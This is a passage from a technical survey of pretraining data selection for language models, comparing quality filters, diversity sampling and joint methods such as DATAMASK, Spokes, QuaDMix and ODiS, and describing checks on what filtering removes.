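Published comparisons can make random selection look stronger than it would be on raw data, because the pool has often been cleaned already. C4's makers had removed much of its worst text, and fine-tuning sets contain hardly any text that bad. A quality score helps less when the pool is closer to uniform in quality. Random selection also has an advantage when the test text comes from the same source as the pool.

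On less thoroughly cleaned text, random selection can be a poor choice. Mizrahi and colleagues trained their unfiltered models on what was in effect a random sample of a 24-trillion-token pool that had received only rule-based cleaning. With 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, such a model scored 54.6% on MMLU, while one trained on the top 10% as ranked by a DCLM-style classifier scored 63.1%. On HellaSwag the two were almost level, at 60.5% and 60.4%. Training on unfiltered text would have taken about 4.7 times as much compute to match the accuracy of their own benchmark-targeted selection.

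## Selecting for quality and coverage together

Quality filters help most on dirty text and small budgets, while coverage samplers help most on uneven mixtures. Taking either too far can do harm, so several groups have tried to combine them. Some discard documents below a minimum quality and select broadly from the rest, and others put a quality score and a coverage score into one formula. A third approach chooses how often to sample each subject at each level of quality. A fourth splits the quality score into parts that favour different documents.

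### A quality floor, then diversification

The simplest way to combine quality and coverage is to discard every document below a quality floor, then run a coverage sampler on the rest. In the invented corpus, a floor just above 0.01 removes the garbled pages, and the sampler then produces the selection mentioned earlier, with 100 documents of each remaining kind. If the developer reversed the steps, the sampler would give 50 of the 400 places to garbled pages, and the floor would then leave only 350 documents.

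The height of the floor also matters. A floor of 0.3 removes the shop pages too, which leaves 450 documents for 400 places. An even split would take 133 of each remaining kind, but there are only 100 articles and 100 code pages, so the sampler takes all of those and 200 forum posts. Selecting by the rater's scores alone gave the same set. Diversification can change the selection only if much more text survives the floor than the budget requires.

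Fan, Xian and colleagues tested their selection method, DATAMASK, with and without a quality floor, which discards the lowest-quality 40–50% of FineWeb before the method diversifies the rest. With the floor, the trained model averaged 45.0% on their tests instead of 44.3%, and selection took 10 hours instead of 18 on 384 GPUs. In their main experiment, a model trained on unselected FineWeb scored 44.9%. If the training set-up was the same, selection without a floor produced a worse model than no selection.

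Their quality score is the sum of three classifiers' ratings, each from 0 to 5, and the floor is a total of 4. They read samples by hand and found that most documents below 4 were poor; their examples are mainly addresses and advertisements. In their breakdown, about 53% of FineWeb's documents score below 4, so the "40–50%" figure may be a share of tokens rather than documents.

### One formula with a weight

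A floor ignores differences in quality among the documents that pass it. A weighted objective takes them into account. In the form that Fan and colleagues use, the developer looks for the set U that maximises

f(U) = λ × quality(U) + (1 − λ) × diversity(U)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

For the invented corpus, let quality be the average of the rater's scores, and let diversity be 1 − Σ q(g)², where q(g) is the share of the selection in kind g. This is the probability that two random draws from the selection are of different kinds. The rater's selection is half forum posts, a quarter articles and a quarter code, so its diversity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.625.

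| Selection | Quality | Diversity | f at λ = 0.25 | f at λ = 0.5 | f at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratings | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.644 |
| 100 of each kind except garbled pages | 0.575 | 0.75 | 0.706 | 0.663 | 0.619 |
| Inverse density | 0.504 | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.649 | 0.577 |

The balanced set scores 0.125 higher in diversity and 0.075 lower in quality than the highest-rated selection. Its combined score is therefore higher when 0.125 × (1 − λ) is more than 0.075 × λ, that is, when λ is below 0.625. By the same reasoning, it beats the inverse-density selection when λ is above about 0.38.

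Those limits depend on how the scores are scaled. If the rater marked documents from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the balanced set would win only for weights between about 0.11 and 0.25, and a weight of 0.5 would favour the highest-rated documents. So a weight that works for one pair of scores can't be reused with another pair without checking their ranges.

The balanced set also scores below the best selection at λ = 0.5, which has all 100 articles, all 100 code pages, about 119 forum posts, 59 shop pages and 21 garbled pages, for a total of 0.670. The garbled pages are selected because they differ from everything else, and they drop out only when λ is above about 0.6. A weighted formula may therefore still need a quality floor, as Fan and colleagues found when their method began to pick extremely low-quality text.

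### How DATAMASK finds the set

The number of possible selections is far too large to check them all. DATAMASK searches for a good one by trial and error:

1. Give every document a number, called a logit, and use a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
2. Use these probabilities to draw 128 trial selections, each of the required size.
3. Calculate f for each trial, subtract the average of the 128 values and divide by their standard deviation.
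4. Adjust the logits to make the selections with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

Each round of adjustments follows an estimate of the gradient, called a policy gradient:

gradient ≈ (1/128) × Σ (f_j − average f) / (standard deviation of f) × ∇ ln P(selection j)

P(selection j) is the probability of drawing trial j, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the logits. The method needs only the value of f, so a developer can use any measure of quality or diversity, even one without a usable derivative. After about 10,000 rounds, the final logits determine which documents to keep.

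Fan and colleagues ran the procedure separately on random groups of 1 million documents, using only 5% of each group in each round. Starting high-quality documents with higher logits saved time without changing the final scores much. Selection took 15 hours on 384 GPUs, while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens took about two days. For DiSF, the measure of spread across embedding directions, the procedure took 98.9% less time than a greedy algorithm.

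The final dataset, FineWeb-Mask, has 1.5 trillion tokens, about a tenth of FineWeb. To select it, they used average pairwise similarity as the diversity measure and set λ to 0.5. They trained two models from scratch on each of several datasets. One has 1.5 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters that uses only 680 million of them for any one token. The table gives the models' average accuracy on 12 tests.

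| Training data | 1.5B model | 1.5B model, without TriviaQA | 7B mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 44.9% | 45.8% | 50.7% |
| FineWeb after semantic deduplication | 43.8% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 46.8% | 47.7% | 51.2% |
| FineWeb filtered with the DCLM classifier | 46.9% | 47.6% | 52.2% |
| FineWebPro | 47.2% | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Joint selection (FineWeb-Mask) | 48.1% | 48.1% | 52.6% |

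The second column of results leaves out TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, on which joint selection did unusually well. The smaller model scored 47.3% on it after joint selection, 38.6% after FineWebPro (a cleaned 100-billion-token part of FineWeb) and 35.2% after FineWeb. Without TriviaQA, joint selection's lead over FineWebPro shrinks from 0.9 points to about 0.1. On the larger model, joint selection goes from leading the DCLM filter to trailing it by about 0.2 points.

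The advantage on TriviaQA is probably real, since it was large for both models. But it may come partly from the quality score, one part of which measures how closely a page resembles those Wikipedia cites. Joint selection also did worse than plain FineWeb on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, by 2.5 points on the smaller model and 3.8 on the larger, which is surprising for a method designed to preserve coverage.

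The clearest evidence for including diversity comes from varying λ while keeping the quality score and floor the same. Joint selection beat the quality-only setting (λ = 1) when diversity was measured by pairwise similarity or facility location, but adding diversity made the results worse with DiSF. With pairwise similarity, the best results came with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Although λ = 0.5 weights the two scores equally, quality counted for much more than diversity unless Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores. The quality score can range from 0 to 15, while in one test optimisation changed the average pairwise similarity only from 0.710 to 0.683.

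### Why the gains from quality-only selection fade

Fan and colleagues found that models trained on quality-filtered subsets of FineWeb improved quickly at first, then lost part of their lead over a model trained on FineWeb itself. Repeated data can't explain this for subsets such as FineWeb-Edu, which had more than a trillion tokens, because the training run used only 400 billion. More likely, a strict filter picks many documents on similar subjects in a similar style, so the model learns a lot from the first ones and less from each later one, while a model trained on the whole pool keeps getting new material.

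They tested this on a more repetitive pool, which they made by dividing FineWeb into 10,000 clusters of similar documents and taking 500 clusters at random, about 500 billion tokens in all. A model trained on the top 20% by quality led early, but the model trained on the whole pool caught up. In the body of the paper they write that the quality-only model finished behind, but in the appendix they write only that the other model caught up.

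Some of this fading may come from repeated text. The top 20% is about 100 billion tokens, so a run of 400 billion tokens passes over it four times, while the full pool is large enough that no text repeats. The joint selection was the same size as the top 20% and still did best, so repetition can't explain all of the fading.

Fan and colleagues plotted quality against diversity for 400 clusters and found repetitive clusters among both good and bad text. A sampler that selects only for diversity therefore thins out good articles on a popular subject as readily as advertisements, which may be why semantic deduplication by itself did worse than no selection. A quality filter removes the repetitive advertisements but keeps all the similar good articles. A joint objective can thin out both groups while removing more of the advertisements.

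The joint selection, FineWeb-Mask, was less lopsided than the quality-filtered FineWeb-Edu. When a classifier sorted a million documents from each dataset by subject, FineWeb-Edu had far more text on science and technology, health and history than FineWeb, and FineWeb-Mask fell between the two. Quality filters also preferred long documents, while diversity measures preferred short ones, and the joint selection was again in between. Fan and colleagues suggest that quality classifiers prefer long documents because of the examples they are trained on. Diversity measures may prefer short ones because embeddings average over all the tokens in a document, which tends to make long documents look alike.

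### Spokes: diversity of training updates

The method of Lee and colleagues, Spokes, also combines the two scores in one objective, but it measures diversity differently. For each document, they calculate the gradient of a small language model's loss, which is the direction in which training on that document would change the model's parameters. Two documents are similar if they would change the model in similar ways. To save computing, they use only the last two layers of the model and compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers. They then maximise

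α × ln(average quality) + (1 − α) × ln(Vendi score of the gradients)

where the Vendi score counts the effective number of different documents.

The logarithms solve the problem of units, because multiplying every quality score by 5 only adds a constant to the first term and doesn't change which documents are chosen.

Spokes replaces the yes-or-no choice for each document with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, it multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on how much increasing that weight would raise the objective, then rescales them all. After fewer than 20 steps, it keeps the documents with the largest weights. Lee and colleagues report about 8 GPU-hours for this optimisation, compared with 16 for semantic deduplication and 576 to train each model.

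They set α to 0.001 for a subset of DCLM and 0.0005 for FineWeb. Such small values can still matter, probably because each gradient has only 1,024 numbers and the DCLM pool has 173 million documents. Many selections must then have almost the same Vendi score, so a slight preference for quality is enough to decide among them.

Lee and colleagues chose α without using the test scores. They compared the joint selection with the quality-only and diversity-only selections, and picked a value that gave substantial overlap with both. Each selection kept about half the pool, so two unrelated selections would share about 50% of their documents. The overlaps on DCLM, 68.8% and 64.8%, aren't very far above that.

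They trained models with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and tested them on ten benchmarks. They report that joint selection beat quality-only selection by 1.0 point on DCLM and 1.9 on FineWeb, and their table of results supports both figures. The table here also gives averages without BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

| Selection | DCLM | DCLM, without BoolQ | FineWeb | FineWeb, without BoolQ |
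|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Semantic deduplication | 52.5% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 41.9% |
| Diversity only | 52.9% | 51.8% | 45.6% | 44.3% |
| Quality only | 53.0% | 51.8% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 44.6% |

Most of the gain over quality-only selection on FineWeb comes from BoolQ, where the quality-only model scored 49.5% and the jointly selected one 63.7%. Without BoolQ, the gain falls from 1.9 points to about 0.6. BoolQ is also the reason quality filtering appears to do worse than random selection on FineWeb. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, explains that the developers dropped BoolQ from their own evaluation because models tend to swing between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no". The 14-point gap may therefore be weak evidence about the training data.

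The DCLM result is more robust, since the gain is still about 0.9 points without BoolQ. The jointly selected documents had a lower average quality score than those selected for quality alone (2.95 against 3.18), so the improvement can't have come from higher scores.

### QuaDMix: a sampling curve for each subject

A single weight makes the same trade-off for every subject. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QuaDMix*, instead gave each subject its own settings. They sorted RefinedWeb, which has about 570 billion tokens, into 26 subjects and scored every document with Ask-LLM, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the DCLM classifier. Within each subject, they combined the three scores into a weighted average and ranked the documents from r = 0 for the best to r = 1 for the worst. The number of copies of a document in the training set is

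copies(r) = (2 / (1 + e^(−λ(ω − r))))^η + ε, if r ≤ ω
copies(r) = ε, if r > ω

Here λ sets how steeply the curve falls and isn't the weight from the earlier formula. The threshold ω sets how much of the subject to keep, η sets how many extra copies the best documents get, and ε adds a small amount of everything else. A value of 1.3 means one copy of the document and a 30% chance of a second.

For example, if λ is 50, ω is 0.1 and η is 1, the best document in a subject gets about 1.99 copies, one at r = 0.05 gets 1.85, and one at the threshold gets exactly 1. Documents ranked below the threshold get ε copies. Liu, Zhou and colleagues searched only values of ω up to 0.1 and of ε up to 0.001, so their curves are close to a strict cut-off for each subject, with up to two copies of the best text and almost none of the bottom 90%.

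To choose the 182 settings, seven for each of the 26 subjects, Liu, Zhou and colleagues generated 3,000 random combinations. They built a dataset with each and trained a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of it. They then fitted a regression model to predict the loss of these small models from the settings, used it to evaluate 100,000 new combinations, and averaged the ten with the lowest predicted loss. Training the 3,000 small models took about 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,300 for one of the main models. Such a search makes sense only if a developer plans to use the result for many models or a much larger one.

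They ran the search twice, judging the small models once by how well they predicted a set of instructions and answers, and once by how well they predicted the training questions of five benchmarks. They then trained models with 530 million parameters on each selection for 500 billion tokens.

| Selection | Distinct tokens | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 billion | 32.3% |
| Subject shares tuned, quality ignored | 500 billion | 33.6% |
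| Ask-LLM, top documents | 30 billion | 35.5% |
| DCLM classifier, top documents | 30 billion | 36.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier, top documents | 30 billion | 37.4% |
| QuaDMix, tuned on instructions | 30 billion | 39.0% |
| QuaDMix, tuned on benchmark questions | 30 billion | 39.5% |

The 7.2-point gain in the abstract compares the last row with random selection. The gain over the best single classifier is 2.1 points, or 1.6 for the version that didn't use benchmark questions. The 1.6-point gain is the fairer comparison, because the other version used questions from five benchmarks that were all among the nine tests or in the same groups of questions.

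In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiment with QuaDMix, most of the improvement seems to come from combining quality scores, and less from giving each subject its own curve. With only one score, QuaDMix did about as well as taking the top documents by that score. It averaged 35.2% with Ask-LLM, which is 0.3 points worse, and 37.3% with the DCLM classifier, which is 0.6 points better. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, every published figure is identical to the top-documents result, so the same run may be listed twice. Combining the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM scores raised the average to 38.7%, and adding Ask-LLM raised it to 39.0%.

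Loosening the curves to let in 90 or 180 billion tokens lowered the average to 36.8% and 35.1%, respectively, even though the strictest selection had to be repeated nearly 17 times in training. This is consistent with other evidence that small models do well when trained on strict selections, but it doesn't show how a large model would do.

The size of the small models is another weakness. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) trained small models and billion-parameter models on the same data mixtures and compared how they ranked them. The rank correlation was 0.73 for small models with 1 million parameters and about 0.89 or more for those with at least 15 million. *Olmix* also found that the public code for RegMix, the method that QuaDMix adapted, builds models with closer to 15 million parameters than the stated 1 million. QuaDMix's models may therefore also have been larger than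 stated.

Other methods balance quality and diversity at a finer level than whole datasets. *SampleMix* (2025) weights each document by its quality and diversity, and these weights determine each source's share of the data. *Quad* (2024) groups documents into clusters and favours clusters whose samples have helped a model most or that it has rarely sampled. *Meta-rater* (2025) trains small models to learn how to weight many quality scores.

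### ODiS: different kinds of quality

ODiS, a method from He and colleagues, selects data using the uncorrelated components mentioned earlier, which principal component analysis derives from a language model's ratings on 11 criteria. It has no separate diversity score. Many of the original ratings rise and fall together, so averaging them counts the same feature several times.

If there are just two ratings, depth a and richness b, which have equal variance and tend to rise together, the first new score is (a + b)/√2 and the second is (a − b)/√2. A document that is both deep and rich scores high on the first, while one that is deep but covers little ground scores high on the second. Taking the top documents on each score therefore selects some that averaging the two ratings would miss.

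He and colleagues trained a separate small classifier to predict each of the first four components, ran all four over Nemotron-CC, and took the top 25 billion tokens by each. The four selections overlapped by less than 2%, so their union was close to 100 billion tokens. The published algorithm takes this union, although one sentence in the paper describes keeping only documents that pass all four thresholds, which would leave almost nothing given so little overlap.

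They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

| Selection | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.2% |
| Lowest perplexity | 62.7% |
| Random sample from the 700 billion tokens with the lowest perplexity | 63.9% |
| ODiS, first component only | 57.1% |
| ODiS, first four components | 65.6% or 66.3% |
| ODiS, first six components | 66.5% |

The paper reports the result for four components twice, with different scores for what seems to be the same experiment. The main table gives its average as 66.0%, but the five scores in that row average 66.3%. Either way, ODiS beat random selection by more than two points. He and colleagues conclude that performance stops improving after four components, although six gave the highest score in their table.

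The documents ODiS selected were farther apart in embedding space than those the other methods selected, even though ODiS didn't use embeddings to choose them. But documents with different kinds of quality needn't cover different subjects. For instance, nothing in ODiS favors an ordinary shop page, because it always takes the documents ranked highest on some kind of quality. It spreads the selection across kinds of quality, so its coverage of the pool depends on how well those kinds correspond to subjects and styles.

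### How the developers set the weights, and how much is chance

The methods differ in how much their developers could tune the settings to the tests. Each gain in the table is measured against the best quality-based alternative in the same paper.

| Method | How its inventors set the balance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DATAMASK | Trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each of several values of λ and compared their average accuracy | 0.9 points on one model, 0.4 on the other |
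| Spokes | Compared the overlap with quality-only and diversity-only selections | 1.0 points on one dataset, 1.9 on the other |
| QuaDMix | Trained 3,000 tiny models and predicted the best settings | 1.6 or 2.1 points |
| ODiS | Split the budget equally among the components, after trying one to six | 1.7 or 2.4 points |

Choosing a setting on the same tests used to evaluate a method makes its gain look larger than it is. Fan and colleagues apparently chose λ this way, although several values of λ worked well, which reduces the concern. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing α without using test results.

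None of the four papers gives a range of results from repeated training runs on the same selection. Fan and colleagues repeated their selection procedure with three random seeds and got almost the same scores for the selected sets, which shows only that the search is stable. He and colleagues say they averaged several experiments but do not give the spread. The two results for four components suggest that scores from apparently identical set-ups can differ by 0.7 points.

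The choice of test questions also adds random variation, as in the leverage-sampling comparison, and the standard error for an average of ten tests is around half a point. The gains for DATAMASK, and for Spokes on DCLM, could therefore be mostly chance. The QuaDMix and ODiS gains are harder to attribute to chance, but both were measured on small models, in the papers that proposed the methods. Still, four groups using different data, scores and algorithms all found that selecting for quality and coverage together worked better than selecting for quality alone, which supports the general idea.

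### What the developers of open models do

Published recipes for large open models use simpler methods than these. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's web pages came from DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% of a cleaned crawl as ranked by the DCLM classifier. The developers got coverage beyond ordinary web pages by adding academic papers, code, mathematics and Wikipedia as separate sources, rather than through the sampling rule.

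For Olmo 3, which has 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, the developers changed the rule. They began with 252.6 billion web pages. Rule-based filtering of bad pages left 38.7 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. They removed duplicates aggressively so that any repetition in the final data would be deliberate. They then sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 equal tiers by quality score, which gave 480 groups.

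Next, to set each topic's share, they trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts each test result from the mixture. They then looked for the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on how often any topic's data could repeat. This mixture contained much more science, mathematics and software than the pool. In models with 1 billion parameters, it lowered the loss on test answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte compared with the pool's own proportions, but raised it on 13 of 54 tests, by at most 0.035.

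These shares depend on the tests used to choose them, and the best mixture shifted accordingly when the developers emphasised mathematics, coding or question answering. They kept four benchmarks out of all development decisions to check whether they had adapted the data too closely to the others.

Within each topic, a curve sets the number of copies for each quality tier, much as in QuaDMix. The copies must add up to the topic's share of the tokens, and no tier can have more than seven copies. Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and its share is 120 billion. One possible curve has seven copies of the best 5% (35 billion tokens), an average of about 1.5 copies of the next 55%, and none of the bottom 40%.

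This rule draws on a smaller part of the pool than a flat cut-off does. To select 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, a flat cut-off takes one copy of the top 25%. Three copies of the top 5% supply 150 billion tokens, and single copies of the next 10% supply the rest, so the selection reaches only the top 15%. *Olmo 3* reports that repeating the best text worked better than the flat cut-off when data was scarce. The final mixture drew 4.51 trillion web tokens from a pool of 8.14 trillion. A flat cut-off would have needed about 55% of the pool's tokens, but the mixture used only about 33% of its documents. The topic shares therefore set the balance among topics, and the curves favour quality within each topic.

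Reflection AI used the same kind of curve for Beam, a much larger model with 501 billion parameters. It kept the top nine of twenty quality tiers, or 45% of the web tokens, to get broader coverage. This cutoff is much looser than the top 10% used for OLMo 2, as one would expect with a larger training budget.

Chen, Murray and colleagues, who developed the mixing method for Olmo 3, also found that billion-parameter models did worse when trained on the mixture predicted to be best than on one kept closer to the pool's own proportions. They chose the better mixture by minimising the predicted loss plus a penalty of 0.05 times the mixture's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pool. They attribute the penalty's benefit to errors in the predictions, since both the fitted formula and the small models are imperfect guides to a large model. The softmax draw for QuRating maximises a score minus the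 same kind of penalty.

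## Checking what a selection removed and whether the tests can show it

Even a carefully tuned selection rule can remove a kind of text that nobody meant to lose. Four checks can catch this. In order of increasing effort, they are comparing the mixture of text before and after each step, measuring how similar the selected documents are to one another, reading documents from both sides of the cut-off, and training small models on the selection to test them on several kinds of text.

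### Comparing the mixture at each step

The first check needs a random sample of documents from before and after each step, with each document's topic, format, language and length. The earlier formula for a selection's mixture, rearranged, gives the fraction of each kind that the step kept:

s(g) = r × q(g) / p(g)

p(g) and q(g) are the shares of kind g before and after the step, and r is the share of all documents that the step kept. If a step keeps 40% of the documents and halves the share of recipes, it keeps only 20% of the recipes. Measuring changes in rare kinds takes large samples. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the pool will appear about 10 times in 10,000 documents, give or take 3, so a sample of that size can't reliably show whether a filter halved the kind's share.

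*CuraWeb* reports such figures for a two-trillion-token English dataset. Its table gives the shares of documents about code, mathematics and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) after each step. Average document length is counted in n-grams, which is roughly the number of words.

| After this step | Code | Mathematics | STEM | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | 0.89% | 1.66% | 19.7% | 251 |
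| Writing-quality filter | 0.80% | 1.70% | 20.4% | 198 |
| Removal of near-copies | 0.92% | 1.79% | 25.1% | 183 |
| Removal of semantic duplicates | 0.85% | 1.55% | 19.5% | 169 |
| Content-value filter | 1.60% | 2.71% | 30.5% | 257 |
| Final weighted sampling | 2.54% | 3.83% | 33.6% | 291 |

The fourth row shows that semantic deduplication removed 19% of all documents. The formula implies that it removed about 37% of the STEM documents and 13% of the rest, even though CuraWeb's makers designed this step to protect technical pages. The result may still be right, because technical sites hold many calculators and reference sheets built from one template, but confirming this would require reading the deleted pages.

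Entropy, −Σ q(g) log₂ q(g), summarises a topic mixture in one number, and 2 to the power of the entropy is the effective number of equally common topics. Across 26 topics, raw Common Crawl has an entropy of 4.44 bits, or about 22 effective topics. Nemotron-CC has 21, DCLM and CuraWeb have 20 each, and FineWeb-Edu has only 13. FineWeb-Edu's three largest topics make up 48.2% of its documents, compared with 26.5% for CuraWeb. This concentration fits the tilt toward science, health and history that Fan and colleagues found.

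DCLM and Nemotron-CC have slightly more balanced topic distributions than CuraWeb when measured by entropy, although the CuraWeb paper calls its own the most balanced of the five filtered datasets it compares. A strict quality classifier therefore doesn't always narrow the range of topics much, though FineWeb-Edu's did. The content-value filter accounts for about two-thirds of the entropy lost in CuraWeb's pipeline, according to the paper's own figures, but the paper attributes most of the loss to the final sampling.

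Fan and colleagues found that quality and diversity methods tend to change document length in opposite directions, so length needs its own check. In the CuraWeb pipeline, the two deduplication steps reduced the average document length from 198 to 169, and the content-value filter then raised it to 257. The writing-quality filter had shortened documents, so the pattern has exceptions. When length changes, the mixture measured by documents differs from the mixture measured by tokens, and the model trains on tokens.

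### Whose pages the filters remove

Topic shares give little information about who wrote the text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it over 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. These articles are similar in kind and come from places with known census data. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores.

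Subject and style may be part of the reason. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and each doubling in length raised it by 9. The classifier's scores also did not match the factual reliability of news sources or literary acclaim. The newspapers were not a random sample, since all of them used the same website template, but the study shows how a classifier can favour some groups of authors even with no information about who wrote the text.

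In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) also looked at adults' websites. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. The table shows how often one of these filters, the Gopher rules, removed that page.

| Grouping | Removed least often | Removed most often |
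|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Occupation | Counsellors, 16% | Jewellery designers, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Lucy and colleagues read pages from the topics that filters removed most and found lists of product names and pages that had probably been mostly pictures. Many of these pages would make poor training text, but removing them also removes much of what people in visual trades publish. Removal rates differ less between regions than between topics, and part of the regional difference may come from differences in topic.

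Language filters can add to the loss. Lucy and colleagues found that these filters can remove English text from countries where English isn't the main language, because they assume each page is in a single language. Perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia also ranked topics much as an English-language detector did (correlation 0.86), so a developer who uses both may be filtering twice for similar features.

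The same kind of filter can shift the mix of topics in opposite directions in two languages. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) selected Romanian web pages for educational value and compared their topics with those of English pages. Food and dining had similar shares in the two languages before filtering, but filtering raised the share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The filtered Romanian text also had much less science, mathematics and technology than the English text, and more finance and business.

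Different classifiers scored the two languages, so a cut-off of 3.5 may not mean the same thing in both. The language model that labelled the Romanian training data agreed with a human annotator on the topic of only 69 of 100 test documents, so some of the difference may be labelling error. Stricter cut-offs also selected longer documents, with the average rising from about 1,700 tokens at a cut-off of 2 to 2,700 at a cut-off of 4.

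For languages with too little good text to train a classifier, a developer can use one trained on other languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to score French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French, and the model trained on its selection did slightly better on average. Turki and colleagues can't tell whether such classifiers recognise good writing or just formatting that the reference sets share across languages. If it is the formatting, using these classifiers would favour the same formatting in many languages.

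### Measuring similarity within the selected set

A developer should use at least two measures of similarity, because measures of spread such as the Vendi score can miss duplicates. The average distance from each document to its nearest neighbour detects duplicates, since it falls to zero if every document has an exact copy. The samples being compared must be the same size, because nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows.

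In Ma and colleagues' comparison of coverage methods, the text that the DCLM-fastText quality filter selected scored as more diverse than a random selection on all seven measures, including the Vendi score, although they describe quality filtering as causing a loss of diversity. For example, the average nearest-neighbour distance was 1.055 for the filter and 1.052 for random selection. Leverage sampling, which picks documents that extend the set in rare directions, reached 1.076.

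Measures of a whole set can also miss the loss of a rare kind of text. Ma and colleagues counted code-related pages in selections that each kept 40% of about 30 million web documents. Random selection kept 1,003, which implies that the pool had about 2,500. Leverage sampling kept 1,879 (about 75%) and DCLM-fastText kept 1,544 (62%). QuRating's scorer kept only 33%, and the classifier from Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, kept 28%, both less than the 40% kept by random selection. Even losing every code page would hardly change an average over the 12 million selected documents.

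### Reading documents from both sides of the cut-off

Labels and distances don't distinguish a garbled page from a rare and useful one, so someone has to read a sample. Turki and colleagues read the 25 highest-ranked and 25 lowest-ranked documents for each classifier, then the 20 that rose most and the 20 that fell most compared with a baseline classifier's ranking. This is a quick way to learn which kinds of documents a classifier ranks high or low. Finding errors near the cut-off requires a separate sample of documents just above and just below it, and readers should not know which side each one came from.

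Even a small sample of rejected text gives a rough estimate of how much good text a filter removed. If 10 of 100 rejected pages turn out to be good, the true share is probably between 5% and 17%. CuraWeb's writing-quality filter rejected about 11 billion documents, so a share in that range would mean it removed 0.6 to 1.9 billion good ones.

CuraWeb's makers checked each of the usual rules in this way, using a model's labels and manual verification. They dropped five rules and loosened three. One rule had rejected any page in which letters made up less than 80% of the characters, which removed pages full of formulas. They lowered that limit to 26%. The revised rules kept 87% of the documents, while the original ones would have kept 33%.

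### When the winner depends on the test

The last check is to train small models, and the result can depend on which tests are used. Ma and colleagues compared selections of web text by accuracy on their seven general tests and by bits per byte on code, where lower is better. They trained some models on web text alone and others on mixtures with 30% code. In the table, the added code is the 50% of a code dataset that leverage sampling selected.

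| Web text selected by | General tests, web only | Code, web only | General tests, code added | Code, code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-fastText, 40% | 50.21% | 2.668 | 51.53% | 0.637 |
| Leverage sampling, 40% | 48.91% | 2.564 | 49.90% | 0.625 |
| Random selection | 47.66% | 2.732 | 49.28% | 0.645 |

When models were trained on web text alone, the quality filter led by 1.3 points on the general tests, but leverage sampling needed about 4% fewer bits on code. A developer who ran only one kind of test would see a clear winner, but which method won would depend on the test. Adding code to the training data greatly improved every model's code score and cut the gap on code to about 2%.

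Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other selections of code. Both times, the quality filter came first on the general tests, though once by only 0.06 points, and trailed the 40% leverage selection on code by about 0.006 bits per byte. In one of the two mixtures, it did worse on code than random selection.

They conclude that quality filtering excludes code, but DCLM-fastText kept more code than random selection, though less than leverage sampling. When trained on web text alone, the model using DCLM-fastText's selection also did better on code than the model using the random selection. The few hundred extra code pages are probably too few to explain this gap by themselves, but DCLM-fastText may also have kept a larger number of technical pages that the code detector missed.

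A developer can use different selection methods for different kinds of data. In the study, using the quality filter for web text and leverage sampling for code gave the best general score. Using leverage sampling for both gave the best code score.

CuraWeb's lead over other datasets also depends on the choice of tests. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 48.1% on ten tests when trained on CuraWeb, compared with 46.3% when trained on DCLM. Almost 90% of that gain came from MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and a set of school arithmetic problems. On the other seven tests the average gain was 0.3 points, and the DCLM model scored 2.6 points higher on one of them.

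### Why random web text and curated text rank methods differently

Sachdeva and colleagues measured perplexity on two kinds of held-out text: a sample of C4, the dataset they were selecting from, and a collection of higher-quality text. Density sampling did best on the C4 text, which they take as a sign that coverage sampling preserves the original training objective, while samplers that also select for quality change it.

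This follows from the formula that Nait Saada and colleagues used for loss on a reference set, which holds for any test text. Only the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test text and the selection depends on which selection is used. If the test text is a random sample of the pool, the divergence is zero when the selection has the pool's mixture, so no selection can beat a random one. A coverage method does well on such a test if it keeps some of every kind of text and stays close to the pool's proportions. If the test text is curated, a filter that shifts the mixture towards similar text will do better.

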